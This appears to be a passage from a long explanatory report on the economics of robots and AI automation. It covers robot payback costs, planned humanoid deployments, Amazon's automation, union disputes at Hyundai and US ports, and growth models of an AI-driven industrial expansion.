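If both the worker and the attendant earn $15 an hour instead of $30, the robot in the last row of the table saves only $5 an hour and takes six years to pay for itself on one shift. Employers do seem to adopt more robots when wages rise. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared similar American manufacturing firms on either side of state borders, using data from 1992 to 2021. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8% relative to the average. For example, if 5% of factories would otherwise have adopted robots, about 5.4% would do so after the increase.

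A company can avoid the initial investment by leasing, which the industry calls "robots as a service". Suppose the robot's maker covers installation and upkeep and charges $8 an hour. A customer who saves $12 an hour on labour and spends $2 on supervision is then $2 an hour better off from the first day. The maker takes on the risk that the customer will return the robot early. After 2,000 hours, it would have received $16,000 for a machine that cost $60,000 to supply and install. It could lease the robot to someone else, but it couldn't recover most of the installation cost. A well-funded start-up might also lease its robots at a loss to win customers, so a low rent doesn't prove that the robots are cheap to run.

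A labour shortage can make a robot pay for itself sooner. Many manufacturers with ageing workforces struggle to find enough skilled operators, according to The Economist. If a machine stands idle because nobody takes the job, a robot saves no wages but lets the company make products it otherwise couldn't. If the idle machine would earn $100 an hour after materials, a robot that runs it at 40% of normal speed brings in $40 an hour, or $38 after supervision, and pays back $60,000 in about 1,600 hours instead of 6,000. The robot doesn't replace a current worker, though the company might have filled the post by offering higher pay.

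### Which announced robots are at work

When companies announce a thousand robots, they may mean a plan, an order, a shipment or machines at work. An order usually commits the customer to pay. A shipped robot has left its maker but may be going to a laboratory. Only robots that do paid work month after month are good evidence that robots are cheaper than people, and even then the maker may be subsidising them.

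Humanoid, a British robot maker, has one of the largest plans. Its head expects to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the factories of Schaeffler, a German industrial supplier, by 2032, according to TimesLIVE's *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*. The first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites. Robots will handle boxes at one, and the companies will test operations at nearly full scale at the other. If they worked at 40% of human speed, 2,000 robots would do the work of 800 people on each shift.

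Schaeffler also has a reason besides wages to support Humanoid, because it will sell the company actuators for its robots' joints. The five-year agreement should cover at least a million actuators, enough for 20,000 robots even if each used 50. That is ten times the upper end of Schaeffler's plan, so the companies are counting on many sales to other customers.

GXO, which runs warehouses for other businesses, has made a more conditional agreement with the American robot maker Apptronik. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the companies will begin trials in working warehouses in 2027, where Apptronik's Apollo robots will pick, pack and sort goods and move containers. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, GXO will lease up to 1,000 of them over four years, starting in North America in late 2027.

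By comparison, factories installed 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, bringing the number in use to about 4.66 million, according to International Federation of Robotics figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The Economist reports that there are 177 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, so even this long-established kind of robot is still rare in most factories.

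### Amazon's million robots and its hiring plans

Amazon uses far more robots than any of these plans would provide. It runs over a million and employs more than 1.5 million people, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Most of the robots move shelves, containers or packages. The first ones, which Amazon acquired with Kiva in 2012, carry whole shelves to workers who would otherwise walk to them. This job suits a robot under the cost formula because the floor is flat, the shelves are standard and a warehouse runs for many hours a day.

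Amazon expects to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026, but it is automating the hardest kind of work more slowly. Its Vulcan robot, which has force sensors and handles individual items, operates in Spokane, Washington, and in Hamburg, and Amazon doesn't plan to use it more widely until 2027.

In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal Amazon documents about hiring, which TRT World's *Amazon bets on ‘cobots’* summarises. Amazon's robotics division aimed to automate up to 75% of operations. This would let the company avoid hiring about 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027, or about $79,000 per avoided hire. Amazon also expected to sell twice as many products by 2033 without a matching increase in staff. An Amazon spokesperson called the documents incomplete and said they did not reflect its broader hiring plans.

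An avoided hire is different from a dismissal, although headline writers often treat them alike. For example, Nusca's (2025) newsletter item *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* describes people Amazon would not need to hire. Nobody loses a job when a company avoids a hire, but someone who would have got one has to look elsewhere. The 500,000 figure is also hard to check, because it depends on how much Amazon would have sold without the robots. According to The Economist, a Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany, now produces about 20 times as much as in 1989 with roughly the same number of workers. That doesn't mean Siemens avoided hiring 19 times the factory's workforce, since without the machines its products would have cost more and it would have sold fewer.

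The number of people in a single warehouse may not fall either. An interviewee told Fortune (2025) that a future warehouse full of Amazon's robots could employ a thousand people or more, because more robots would bring more orders, and with them more errors for people to fix and more machines to maintain. This is compatible with the internal documents, because Amazon could keep a thousand workers in each building and still need fewer new workers for each extra million orders.

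Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Climbs As Amazon Reportedly Plans Automation Initiative* relays a Business Insider report on a more recent proposal to fully automate the stations where packages are loaded onto delivery vans. The proposal includes a $103 million pilot in 2028 and five more sites in 2029 at about $85 million each. The stations would process packages about 2.5 times as fast as current ones. Amazon calls the project an early-stage concept and disputes the costs and dates.

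Robots can also change the jobs that remain. Amazon says it wants them to take over the most physically dangerous tasks. But reports from 2021 and 2022 by a coalition of unions, cited by Infobae, found higher injury rates in Amazon warehouses with robots than in those without. One plausible explanation is that workers who empty the shelves have to keep up with robots that bring them without pause. The unions have a stake in the findings, though, and the warehouses may differ in other ways, such as how many orders they handle.

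### What industrial robots did to employment

The best-known estimates of robots' effect on jobs come from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who studied the United States from 1990 to 2007. They compared areas where industries were adopting many robots with areas where they were adopting few. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, according to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025). Their estimates range from 0.18 to 0.34 points for employment and from 0.25% to 0.5% for wages.

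In an area with 100,000 adults, of whom 60,000 work, one more robot per thousand workers means 60 more robots. The resulting fall of 0.2 percentage points in the share of adults in work means 200 fewer people with jobs, or just over three per robot. A conventional robot can replace more than one person because it is fast and can work several shifts. Workers who lose their wages also spend less in local shops, which may then cut jobs too.

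These estimates describe earlier machines that repeated fixed movements in factories, so multiplying three jobs per robot by the number of humanoids in a company's plan would not reliably predict job losses. A slow humanoid working a single shift might replace less than half a worker, while a fast, general one could replace several, and in many more kinds of workplace.

John Chung and Yong Suk Lee found a different result in later American data, from 2005 to 2016. Robots reduced employment and wages at first, but each new robot was later associated with 13 to 16 additional jobs, according to a summary by ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank that favours automation. Some of the association may arise because growing businesses buy more robots, though the researchers tried to account for this.

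In Germany, robots destroyed manufacturing jobs, but growth in business services offset the loss within local areas, according to the research review in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). Some people can still lose out when total employment is stable. If a factory keeps its older workers and stops hiring young ones, nobody becomes unemployed, but young people lose access to a trade. The new service jobs may also pay less, or go to different people.

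### Why firms with robots grow while others shrink

Studies of individual companies often find that those with robots hire more people, but this doesn't prove that robots create jobs overall, because employment across the industry can still fall. The World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) describes a study of French manufacturing from 2010 to 2015. Hours worked rose by 10.9% at firms that adopted robots, but a 20-point increase in an industry's use of robots reduced its total employment by 3.2%.

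A simplified industry with ten firms of 100 workers each shows how both can happen. Two firms adopt robots, cut their prices and grow to 111 workers each. If total employment falls by 3.2%, to 968, the other eight firms must shrink to about 93 workers each. A researcher who looked only at the two firms with robots would count 22 new jobs and miss the 54 jobs lost at the other eight.

*Robots and Workers*, by Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, uses Dutch records from 2009 to 2020 that track individual workers as well as firms. Firms that adopted robots produced more and used more hours of work, but blue-collar workers who did routine or easily replaced tasks earned less and were less likely to be employed. Other workers gained indirectly. Robots could therefore leave a machine operator worse off and an engineer at the same growing firm better off.

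The latest version of the study, Acemoglu et al. (2025), adds that workers at the adopting firms already differed from those at other firms in earning potential before the robots arrived, so a simple comparison would credit the robots with part of that difference. At competing firms, employment fell but wages rose. These firms may have shed mostly lower-paid workers, which would raise the average wage even if nobody got a raise.

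People who lose their jobs to a machine can suffer financially for a long time. Much of the harm comes from moving to lower-paying firms and occupations, according to Brookings, which gives the example of 19th-century shoemakers whose lifetime earnings never recovered after factories mechanised their craft. Fortune (2026) notes that the research on minimum wages does not measure whether displaced workers find new jobs or what those jobs pay.

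### Whose work robots could do next

Much of the 2026 evidence that AI is reducing opportunities for young workers concerns jobs exposed to software, so it is weak evidence about robots. Robots threaten a different group, workers in jobs that pay less and require less education. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores each occupation's exposure in standard deviations from the average. The lowest-paid group of occupations scores +0.23 and the highest-paid −0.65. The difference is larger for education, from +0.85 for jobs that require the least to −1.22 for jobs that require the most.

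Exposure measures how well robots' abilities match the work, not whether anyone will buy the robots. The most exposed jobs tend to be badly paid, so robots may be able to do them years before employers can save money by using them. Well-paid manual workers in large factories and ports could face robots sooner, and many of them belong to unions.

### Hyundai's union and the Atlas robots

Hyundai Motor, the South Korean carmaker, is part of a group that owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics. In January 2026 the group presented Atlas, a humanoid that it plans to mass-produce and use in its factories. Hyundai's largest union replied that it would not let a single robot onto the production floor without an agreement.

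The union also published its own payback calculation, reported in *Hyundai union moves to block humanoid robots on production lines* (Lee, 2026). Covering a job around the clock takes three workers, who cost 300 million won a year at the average salary of 100 million won ($68,000), while a robot needs only maintenance once Hyundai has bought it. Like Binder's example, this assumes that the robot works as fast as a person. At 40% of human speed, it would do the work of 1.2 people over the three shifts and save 120 million won a year before the cost of supervision. That might still pay for the robot within a year or two, so the union's worry is reasonable even if its figures are too favourable to the robot.

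*Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026) reports that by June the union was preparing to use the threat of a strike to win protection against Atlas. Its members then struck for 60 hours, including their first full-day strike in ten years. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* gives an industry estimate of 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in lost sales. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026) puts the loss at more than 1 trillion won. The higher figure fits the vehicle count better, since it implies about $30,000 per car instead of $13,000. Pay and bonuses were also major issues, so the loss can't be attributed to the dispute over robots alone.

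In the agreement that followed, Hyundai promised to share its progress on new technologies, respond to the changes jointly with the union and hire 500 technical workers by the end of 2028. The two sides will also discuss employment further when Hyundai introduces new businesses, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor's South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026). None of the reported terms allows the union to block a robot, a power it demanded in January. The 500 new workers equal about 1.3% of the union's 39,638 members and may be too few to replace those who retire. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* reports that 61.5% of voters accepted the agreement.

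Hyundai plans to use Atlas first at its plant in the US state of Georgia, starting in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The Korean union doesn't represent the workers there. It had already complained that Hyundai was moving production to Georgia, where the company plans to raise annual capacity from 300,000 to 500,000 vehicles by 2028. If the union made robots too expensive to use in Korea, Hyundai could build more of its cars abroad.

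### A contract that requires an operator

Ports are harder to move than car production, so dockworkers have a stronger bargaining position than car workers. In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days. They returned to work after employers offered a 62% pay increase over six years, but the dispute over automation was not settled until January 2025. Fortune (2025), citing an unnamed source, reported that ports would have more freedom to modernise but would have to hire new workers when they did.

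The signed contract, USMX and ILA's *Master Contract*, runs until September 2030. It bans terminals and container-handling equipment that are fully automated, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", and it bans remotely operated cranes for loading ships. Its article on new technology sets no general hiring quota, but it requires employers to agree on staffing with the union or complete a process that can end in arbitration before they introduce a new system.

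The contract lets employers use remotely operated cranes in the yard, where containers wait in stacks. Each new crane must have its own operator whenever the port is serving ships and trucks at the same time, and that person must control the cargo's movements when loading or unloading the ships or trucks. Software can assist with the stacking, but the contract still requires a human operator however good the software becomes.

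This removes most of the labour saving from the payback calculation. An attendant who looks after 15 robots adds $2 an hour to the cost of each, while an operator on the top basic wage adds $54 an hour to the cost of a single crane. The port has to earn back its investment in other ways, such as fitting more containers into the same space or moving them faster. The top wage will rise to $63 in October 2029, which gives employers more reason to automate, although they will still have few permitted ways to do it.

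The approval process can also take 210 days plus the arbitration hearing, and the employer can't buy the equipment in the meantime. Binder's robot would have paid for itself five times in that period. Local negotiations can last 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle whatever remains, the parties have another 30 to take the dispute to arbitration, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing.

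An employer that breaks the rules must pay a fine of $10,000 a day. Staffing one operator's post around the clock at $54 an hour costs about $1,300 a day, so the employer would have to eliminate about eight posts to save as much as the fine. Counting overtime and benefits, the number would be lower. But if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union can also stop work, which would cost a large port far more than the fine.

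Dockworkers on the Pacific coast belong to a different union with a different contract. According to the employers' association, the contract has clauses that bar the union from interfering with labour-saving devices and that accept fully mechanised and robotic technologies, and the coast's arbitrator has upheld them (PMA, 2025). A port operator in Los Angeles could therefore save a crane operator's wages by using equipment that would need a person at the controls in New York.

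## What the whole economy gains once AI can do physical work

A port or a car plant buys a robot if it costs less than the wages it saves, but the gain to the whole economy depends more on which kind of work is scarce. If AI makes design and planning almost free but people still lay every brick, the number of bricklayers limits how many houses get built.

### An economy with two kinds of work

Suppose an economy needs cognitive work C, such as design and planning, and physical work P, such as building and repair. Its output is

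Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/P)

Both kinds of work start at 1, so output is 1. As AI adds cognitive work, 0.5/C shrinks towards zero, but 0.5/P stays at 0.5. Output can therefore never exceed 2, however good the AI becomes.

| Cognitive work C | Output Y | Value of extra cognitive work | Value of extra physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.02 | 1.65 |
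| Unlimited | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns show how much output rises per unit of work when a small amount of work is added. A robot that adds 0.01 units of physical work raises output by 0.005 at the start and by 0.02 once cognitive work is unlimited. Its owner could then earn up to four times as much for the same work. In this economy, an AI that only gives advice can soon add little more output, and its success makes robots worth building.

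People can also relieve the shortage by moving into physical work. If half the workforce started in cognitive jobs, and all of those workers moved and did physical work as well as the people already doing it, P would double and output would reach 4. AI could direct these workers without robots, but the gain stops once everyone has moved.

### If the two kinds of work can replace each other

The doubling is a result of the formula, which makes it fairly hard to use one kind of work in place of the other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If physical work becomes 1% more expensive relative to cognitive work, buyers use about σ% less of it for each unit of cognitive work. A video call can replace a trip, for example, and a cleverer design may need fewer bolts. The general formula is

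Y = (0.5C^ρ + 0.5P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The first example has σ = 0.5. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(C × P). The table shows what happens when AI multiplies cognitive work by 100 and physical work stays at 1.

| σ | Output with C = 100 | Output with unlimited C | Value of extra physical work with C = 100 | Physical work's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | nearly 100% |
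| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 4.46 | 8 | 3.67 | 82% |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | unlimited | 2.75 | 9% |

Thinking alone hits a ceiling on what it can achieve only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work, is below 1. But even at σ = 2, an extra unit of physical work is worth more than five times what it was at the start, because the economy has become so much richer. Easier substitution therefore weakens the case that robots are essential for growth, but building them is still valuable.

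### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to an economy with many tasks. They call the tasks weak links, because output depends most on the scarcest ones. Suppose machines become infinitely good at some tasks, which together earn a share s of all income, and the output of every other task stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

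G = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When s and σ are both 0.5, G is 2, as in the first example. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with σ still at 0.5, unlimited software would add only about 2% to output.

On Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, cognitive labour earns roughly a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ = 0.3, they calculate that automating all of this labour perfectly would raise GDP by 18%, though their formula gives 19%. The gain is 50% at σ = 0.5 and 238% at σ = 0.75, so the surprisingly small 18% estimate depends heavily on the value of σ, which is uncertain.

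Their evidence for a low σ comes mostly from studies of how easily firms replace workers with equipment. The average in one review of these studies is 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though computing power grew enormously. A low σ would produce this pattern, but those computers could not do most office jobs, and AI may replace other inputs more easily than they did.

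The two economists also simulate growth over time. Automation helps researchers produce ideas, and the ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No economy can have infinite income, so the model isn't usable past that point.

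Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, gives 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario. This figure presumably comes from a later version than the March 2026 draft, which includes a warning that its numbers may change. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because they expect automation to come sooner.

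The historical data are also less solid than the equations. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated them in each period. Their results imply that, across American business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

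*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links could make AI more dangerous even as they delay its benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link, while a company needs nearly every link to grow faster.

### Why more intelligence stops helping

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) separates thinking from physical work, which Jones and Tonetti's main model does not do. Its physical sector includes anything that someone has to do in person, such as surgery, classroom teaching or bricklaying. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, a labour economist, explain in Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* that they wanted to understand why their fields expect such different futures.

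In Penn Today, Kording gives the example of restacking a table's worth of books. A more intelligent person might find a better order, but moving the books by hand still takes a certain minimum time. He and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*. In their main scenario, intelligence and physical work can't easily replace each other, so extra AI adds less and less to output unless physical capacity grows too.

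They expect companies to automate cognitive work first because its price is falling much faster. By their figures, the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. The average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. If robot prices fell as fast as AI prices, that fivefold drop would take 14 months instead of 30 years. Their source for the robot prices dates from 2021, so the 2025 figure was a forecast.

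Automation raises wages by increasing output, which makes every remaining worker more valuable, but it also lowers them by pushing office workers into the physical sector, where more people have to share the same tools and buildings. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, wages first rise and then fall as AI takes over cognitive tasks. If the amount of AI doubles every six months instead, wages keep rising until they level off some time after AI has taken all the cognitive jobs.

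If people readily accept substitutes, such as an online lesson in place of a teacher, AI adds more to output, but wages fall more steeply when automation is nearly complete. In that case, once AI has taken over all the cognitive work, further AI can keep raising wages indefinitely. These results come from illustrative simulations, and several of the settings are not estimated from data. The simulations still show why more machinery matters to workers, since a bricklayer with a better crane produces more.

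The evidence that returns to intelligence are already levelling off is weaker than the theory. Kording and Marinescu cite a Danish study in which chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, and a 2024 American survey that found time savings of 1.4% across all workers. But those people mostly used chatbots that could not complete long tasks, and many firms had not reorganised around them. Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, thinks AGI has arrived and still sees a world that "remains much the same". Either a physical bottleneck or slow adoption could explain that.

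### When computers can do every essential job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens after the bottleneck has gone. He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work given enough computing power, that computing power keeps growing, and that computers can control whatever machines they need for physical work. His model therefore describes an economy that already has capable robots, and it cannot show how long a lack of them would hold back growth.

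He divides work into two types. *Bottleneck work*, such as producing energy and food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. *Supplementary work*, which may include crafts and hospitality, does not. Companies eventually automate all bottleneck work, because otherwise the fixed number of people would limit growth. They may leave some supplementary work to people, who do it cheaply enough that computers are more useful elsewhere.

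From then on, output grows as fast as computing power, and nobody can earn more than the cost of replicating their work. If a machine could do an hour of a nurse's work with $20 of computing and energy, a hospital would pay a nurse at most about $20 an hour. Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy. If total wages stay at 50 while output grows from 100 to 10,000, workers' share of income falls from 50% to 0.5%.

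That result is a long way off by his own figures. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, which would make them equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Computing power would have to double another 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people. The wait would be shorter if AI needs much less computation than a brain does.

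In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo for defining AGI precisely enough to analyse, and say his predictions concern a world with AGI and abundant computing. Fortune (2026) reports him as arguing that most human work won't be automated because it is not important enough. His mathematical result is only that *some* supplementary work may stay with people, though he suggests this could include much of today's work.

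### How fast machines could make more machines

Binder tries to fill the gap Restrepo leaves, by calculating how quickly an economy could build the machines it needs. He uses *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables he uses cover 402 industries in 2017, and related tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

The calculation is easiest to follow with a single industry. For each dollar it produces in a year, it uses up a dollars of materials, spends d dollars replacing worn-out equipment and needs b dollars of equipment in total. If it puts everything left over into new equipment, it grows at the rate

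g = (1 − a − d)/b

For example, suppose a group of factories has $60 million of equipment and produces $100 million of goods a year. It uses $50 million of those goods as materials and $10 million to replace worn-out equipment. The remaining $40 million expands the equipment by two-thirds a year. With continuous compounding, output doubles in just over a year. The full calculation finds the mix of industries that supplies every product in the right amount and lets the whole system grow as fast as possible.

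New factories need new workers, which limits how much existing economies can gain by building more of them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces old equipment. If factories could also produce their own workforce, reinvesting far more would make sense.

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work and that nothing else about production improves. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

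| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at current operating hours | Doubling time with plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

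The delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. That is fast, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and a builder doesn't have to pay for everything on the first day. Even with these delays, output doubles in well under two years. If people consume part of the output, doubling takes two to three years, which would still be extraordinary.

Binder claims in his August article that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. That looks too strong given his own numbers in the series, where such a rise lengthens the doubling time at current operating hours from 1.2 years to 2.1. He also assumes that matching a brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a tenth of the lowest figure Restrepo cites, so a tenfold rise in cost covers only the bottom of Restrepo's range.

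Other assumptions make the estimate too slow. Factories designed around human workers and their wages suit robots poorly, so factory owners would redesign them. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if production methods adapt, before allowing for consumption.

None of these rates would apply as soon as AGI arrived. Investors would first compete for scarce machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive, and factories might hire more people for a while. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while yearly robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

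By his estimate, if the United States put all its current investment in buildings and equipment (13% of GDP) into automated industry, total output would double in about five years. With 0.1% of GDP, it would take only about twelve years, because a sector that keeps doubling soon makes up for a small start.

### Which of those jobs need hands

In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Restaurants, schools and law firms would almost disappear from the calculation, because a factory doesn't need them to make more robots. Whether AI can replace a teacher therefore has little effect on how fast this part of the economy can grow.

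Binder then split the jobs in this heavy-industry core into tasks, using an American catalogue of work activities. More than half of the work either becomes unnecessary or could be done by a remote worker. Much of this work is paperwork, data collection and coordination. Another 6% is operating machines such as cranes, and 8% is perception, such as reading a gauge or inspecting a part. Sensors and existing machinery could handle most of both.

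The remaining 33% needs movement and skilled hands. About half of this manual work is in factories, where engineers can redesign the surroundings to suit a robot. Another 32% is outdoors, and 18% (about 6% of all the work) is maintenance and repair. Clearing a washing machine's filter is most like maintenance and repair work. Every breakdown is a little different, and the repairer has to work around whatever is already there.

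These percentages measure how much labour each type of work takes, not how hard it is to automate. Binder, for instance, hasn't graded the construction tasks one by one. He judges that machines could do them because the pieces are large and the work is coarse. He may well be right, but this is his impression rather than a count of demonstrated abilities.

### From robot factories to very small machines

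Forethought's note on industrial growth arrives at a similar speed through a rougher calculation. In its scenario, AI first directs human workers, and later robots run factories entirely. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints "billion" instead of "trillion", presumably by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, the sector takes about two years to produce as much value as its physical capital is worth. Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

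The note is slightly inconsistent about how long the first doublings of robot numbers would take. The main text gives about a year, while the end of an appendix gives "a few years". The most recent doubling worldwide took six years.

Forethought then expects growth to speed up, because the more robots companies make, the more cheaply they can make them. It estimates that the number of robots must double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If the first three doublings take a year each, and the doubling time halves after every three, the number of robots would be doubling weekly after about six years. By then it would have doubled about 18 times, to 262,000 times the starting number. The calculation assumes that costs keep falling over that whole range, which no manufacturer has come close to testing.

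The third stage is *nanotechnology*, here meaning extremely small machines that can build a wide range of things. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. These animals show that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but not that anyone can design a machine that does so and also makes steel, chips and lorries.

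### If people must still do one task in twenty

Binder replies to the economists that workers can switch tasks. If machines do 19 tasks in 20, the people who did those 19 can all do the twentieth. Production can then grow twentyfold before it needs more people. Jones and Tonetti also consider an economy in which 5% of tasks are never automated, but their formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain when σ = 0.3.

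The two figures are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. The formula assumes that people do no more of the remaining work than before. Binder moves the whole workforce into that work, so 20 times as much of it gets done. If both are right about their part, the gains multiply to 72-fold, because Jones and Tonetti also allow some substitution between tasks. By Jones and Tonetti's equations, twentyfold growth is therefore not too optimistic, provided that workers can move into the remaining work.

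That condition is demanding. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay with people for decades include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Many former accountants could not do either, at least at first. If only a quarter of the freed workers could switch, the limit would be about sixfold instead of twentyfold. If robots could do none of the manual third of Binder's core, the limit would be about threefold even if everyone switched.

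Binder expects engineers to automate the last tasks before the limit matters. If output doubled every year, they would have a little over four years to do it. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, growth is slow even though workers can change tasks, because machines take over tasks slowly. At the start of the simulation, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year in the ordinary case and 4% in the fast one. If those rates stayed constant, automating half of the remaining tasks would take about 40 years in the ordinary case and 17 in the fast one.

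But growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model if machines eventually take over every task. The main disagreement is about when that will happen. Binder's calculation starts when AI can do all the work, while most of Jones and Tonetti's covers the decades before that.

### What could slow the growth

Comparing a 10% growth rate with a yearly doubling is also partly misleading, because Jones and Tonetti measure GDP while Binder measures physical output. Suppose people spend 30% of their money on manufactured goods, and the quantity of goods doubles in a year while services stay the same. GDP grows by roughly 30%. As goods become cheap and their share of spending falls to 10%, the same doubling adds only about 10%. An economy could therefore produce vastly more houses and machines while its GDP grows more slowly, limited by the services that people still provide.

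Companies may also take years to adopt working robots. Binder replies that this would only delay the growth, and that nobody knows the date of AGI to within a decade anyway. He expects AI workers to spread more like skilled immigrants than like railways, because they can fit into existing workplaces. This comparison fits software better than robots, which someone has to manufacture and install.

He thinks demand would hold up through several doublings of physical output. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. This shows that people would want the goods, but not that they could pay for them. If wages fell or many people lost their jobs, what they could buy would depend on who owned the machines and how governments shared the income.

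Energy is a more definite constraint. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. At the costs he expects in 2030, an economy running on solar power and batteries would double in about a year and a half before allowing for delays, while one running on fossil fuels would take a little over ten months. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objects that the four hours of battery storage Binder assumes is not nearly enough for reliable solar power. More storage would cost more and slow growth further. Binder's nuclear option avoids that problem and is slightly faster.

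Governments could also forbid the robots, but in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, an interview from July 2026, Binder argues that competition makes such restraint unstable. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at 80% a year, one that reinvests everything will produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half. A country that refused the robots would fall behind even faster. The argument is strongest for factories, which can move to another country. A government could limit robots in ports, hospitals and private homes without losing the work to a neighbour, because those places can't move.

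The largest uncertainty is whether AGI will be developed. Someone who shared the interview by Moorhouse (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder largely concedes this in his series. He accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but only if AI never fully automates work, and he regards whether it will as a question about technology rather than economics.

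### Governments that need fewer people

The American military funded early input-output research partly to learn how fast industry could switch to making weapons. Full automation would make a country's power depend less on its population. A small state with plenty of raw materials and robot factories could produce more drones and shells than a much larger one without them. If production doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the output.

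Binder worries more about what happens inside countries. Governments have long needed their citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A strike or a refusal to fight does a government little harm if machines do the work and the fighting. Rulers who rely on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and often do. Binder fears that automation could put every government in that position.

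Restrepo's model shows how the tax base could shift from wages to computers and machines. If the owners of these receive nearly all income, a tax on wages raises little, and the government comes to depend on the owners for revenue or owns the machines itself. Citizens could still vote, and some oil-rich countries have remained democracies, including Norway, which had elections and courts long before it had oil. Norway's example suggests that people would do better to decide, while governments still need their work, who controls the machines and who receives the income from them.

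## Safety rules, permits and liability for robots among people

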